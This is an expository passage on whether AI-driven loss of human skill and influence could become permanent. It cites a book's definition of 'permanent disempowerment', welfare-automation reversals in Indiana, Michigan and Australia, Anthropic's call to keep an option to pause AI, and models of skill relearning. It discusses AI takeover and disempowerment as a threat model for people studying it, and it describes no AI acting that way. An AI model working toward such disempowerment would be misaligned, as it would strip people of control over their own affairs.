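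A change can be hard to reverse without being irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. No agency or employer described so far comes close to that. Indiana brought caseworkers back to county offices, Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, and Australia refunded the debts it had collected, although all three took years.

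Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, according to The Decoder. This applies the idea of option value to a whole society, which would need to keep the option usable as well as legal. A government that paused an AI system its hospitals and benefits offices depended on would need people who could do the work in the meantime.

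It is uncertain whether people could relearn that work after a long gap. In Gan and Gan's model, training restores skill however low it has fallen. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people need some remaining skill to learn more, so a population that reached zero could not recover even if the AI disappeared. The same model implies that any skill above zero can grow again once people do the work themselves, but the less skill remains, the slower it grows at first. Growth of this kind takes about twice as long to reach half of full skill from 1% as it does from 10%. Real societies also have books, old records and people in other countries who still know the job. The Finnish accountants relearned their work partly from the manual of the software that had automated it.
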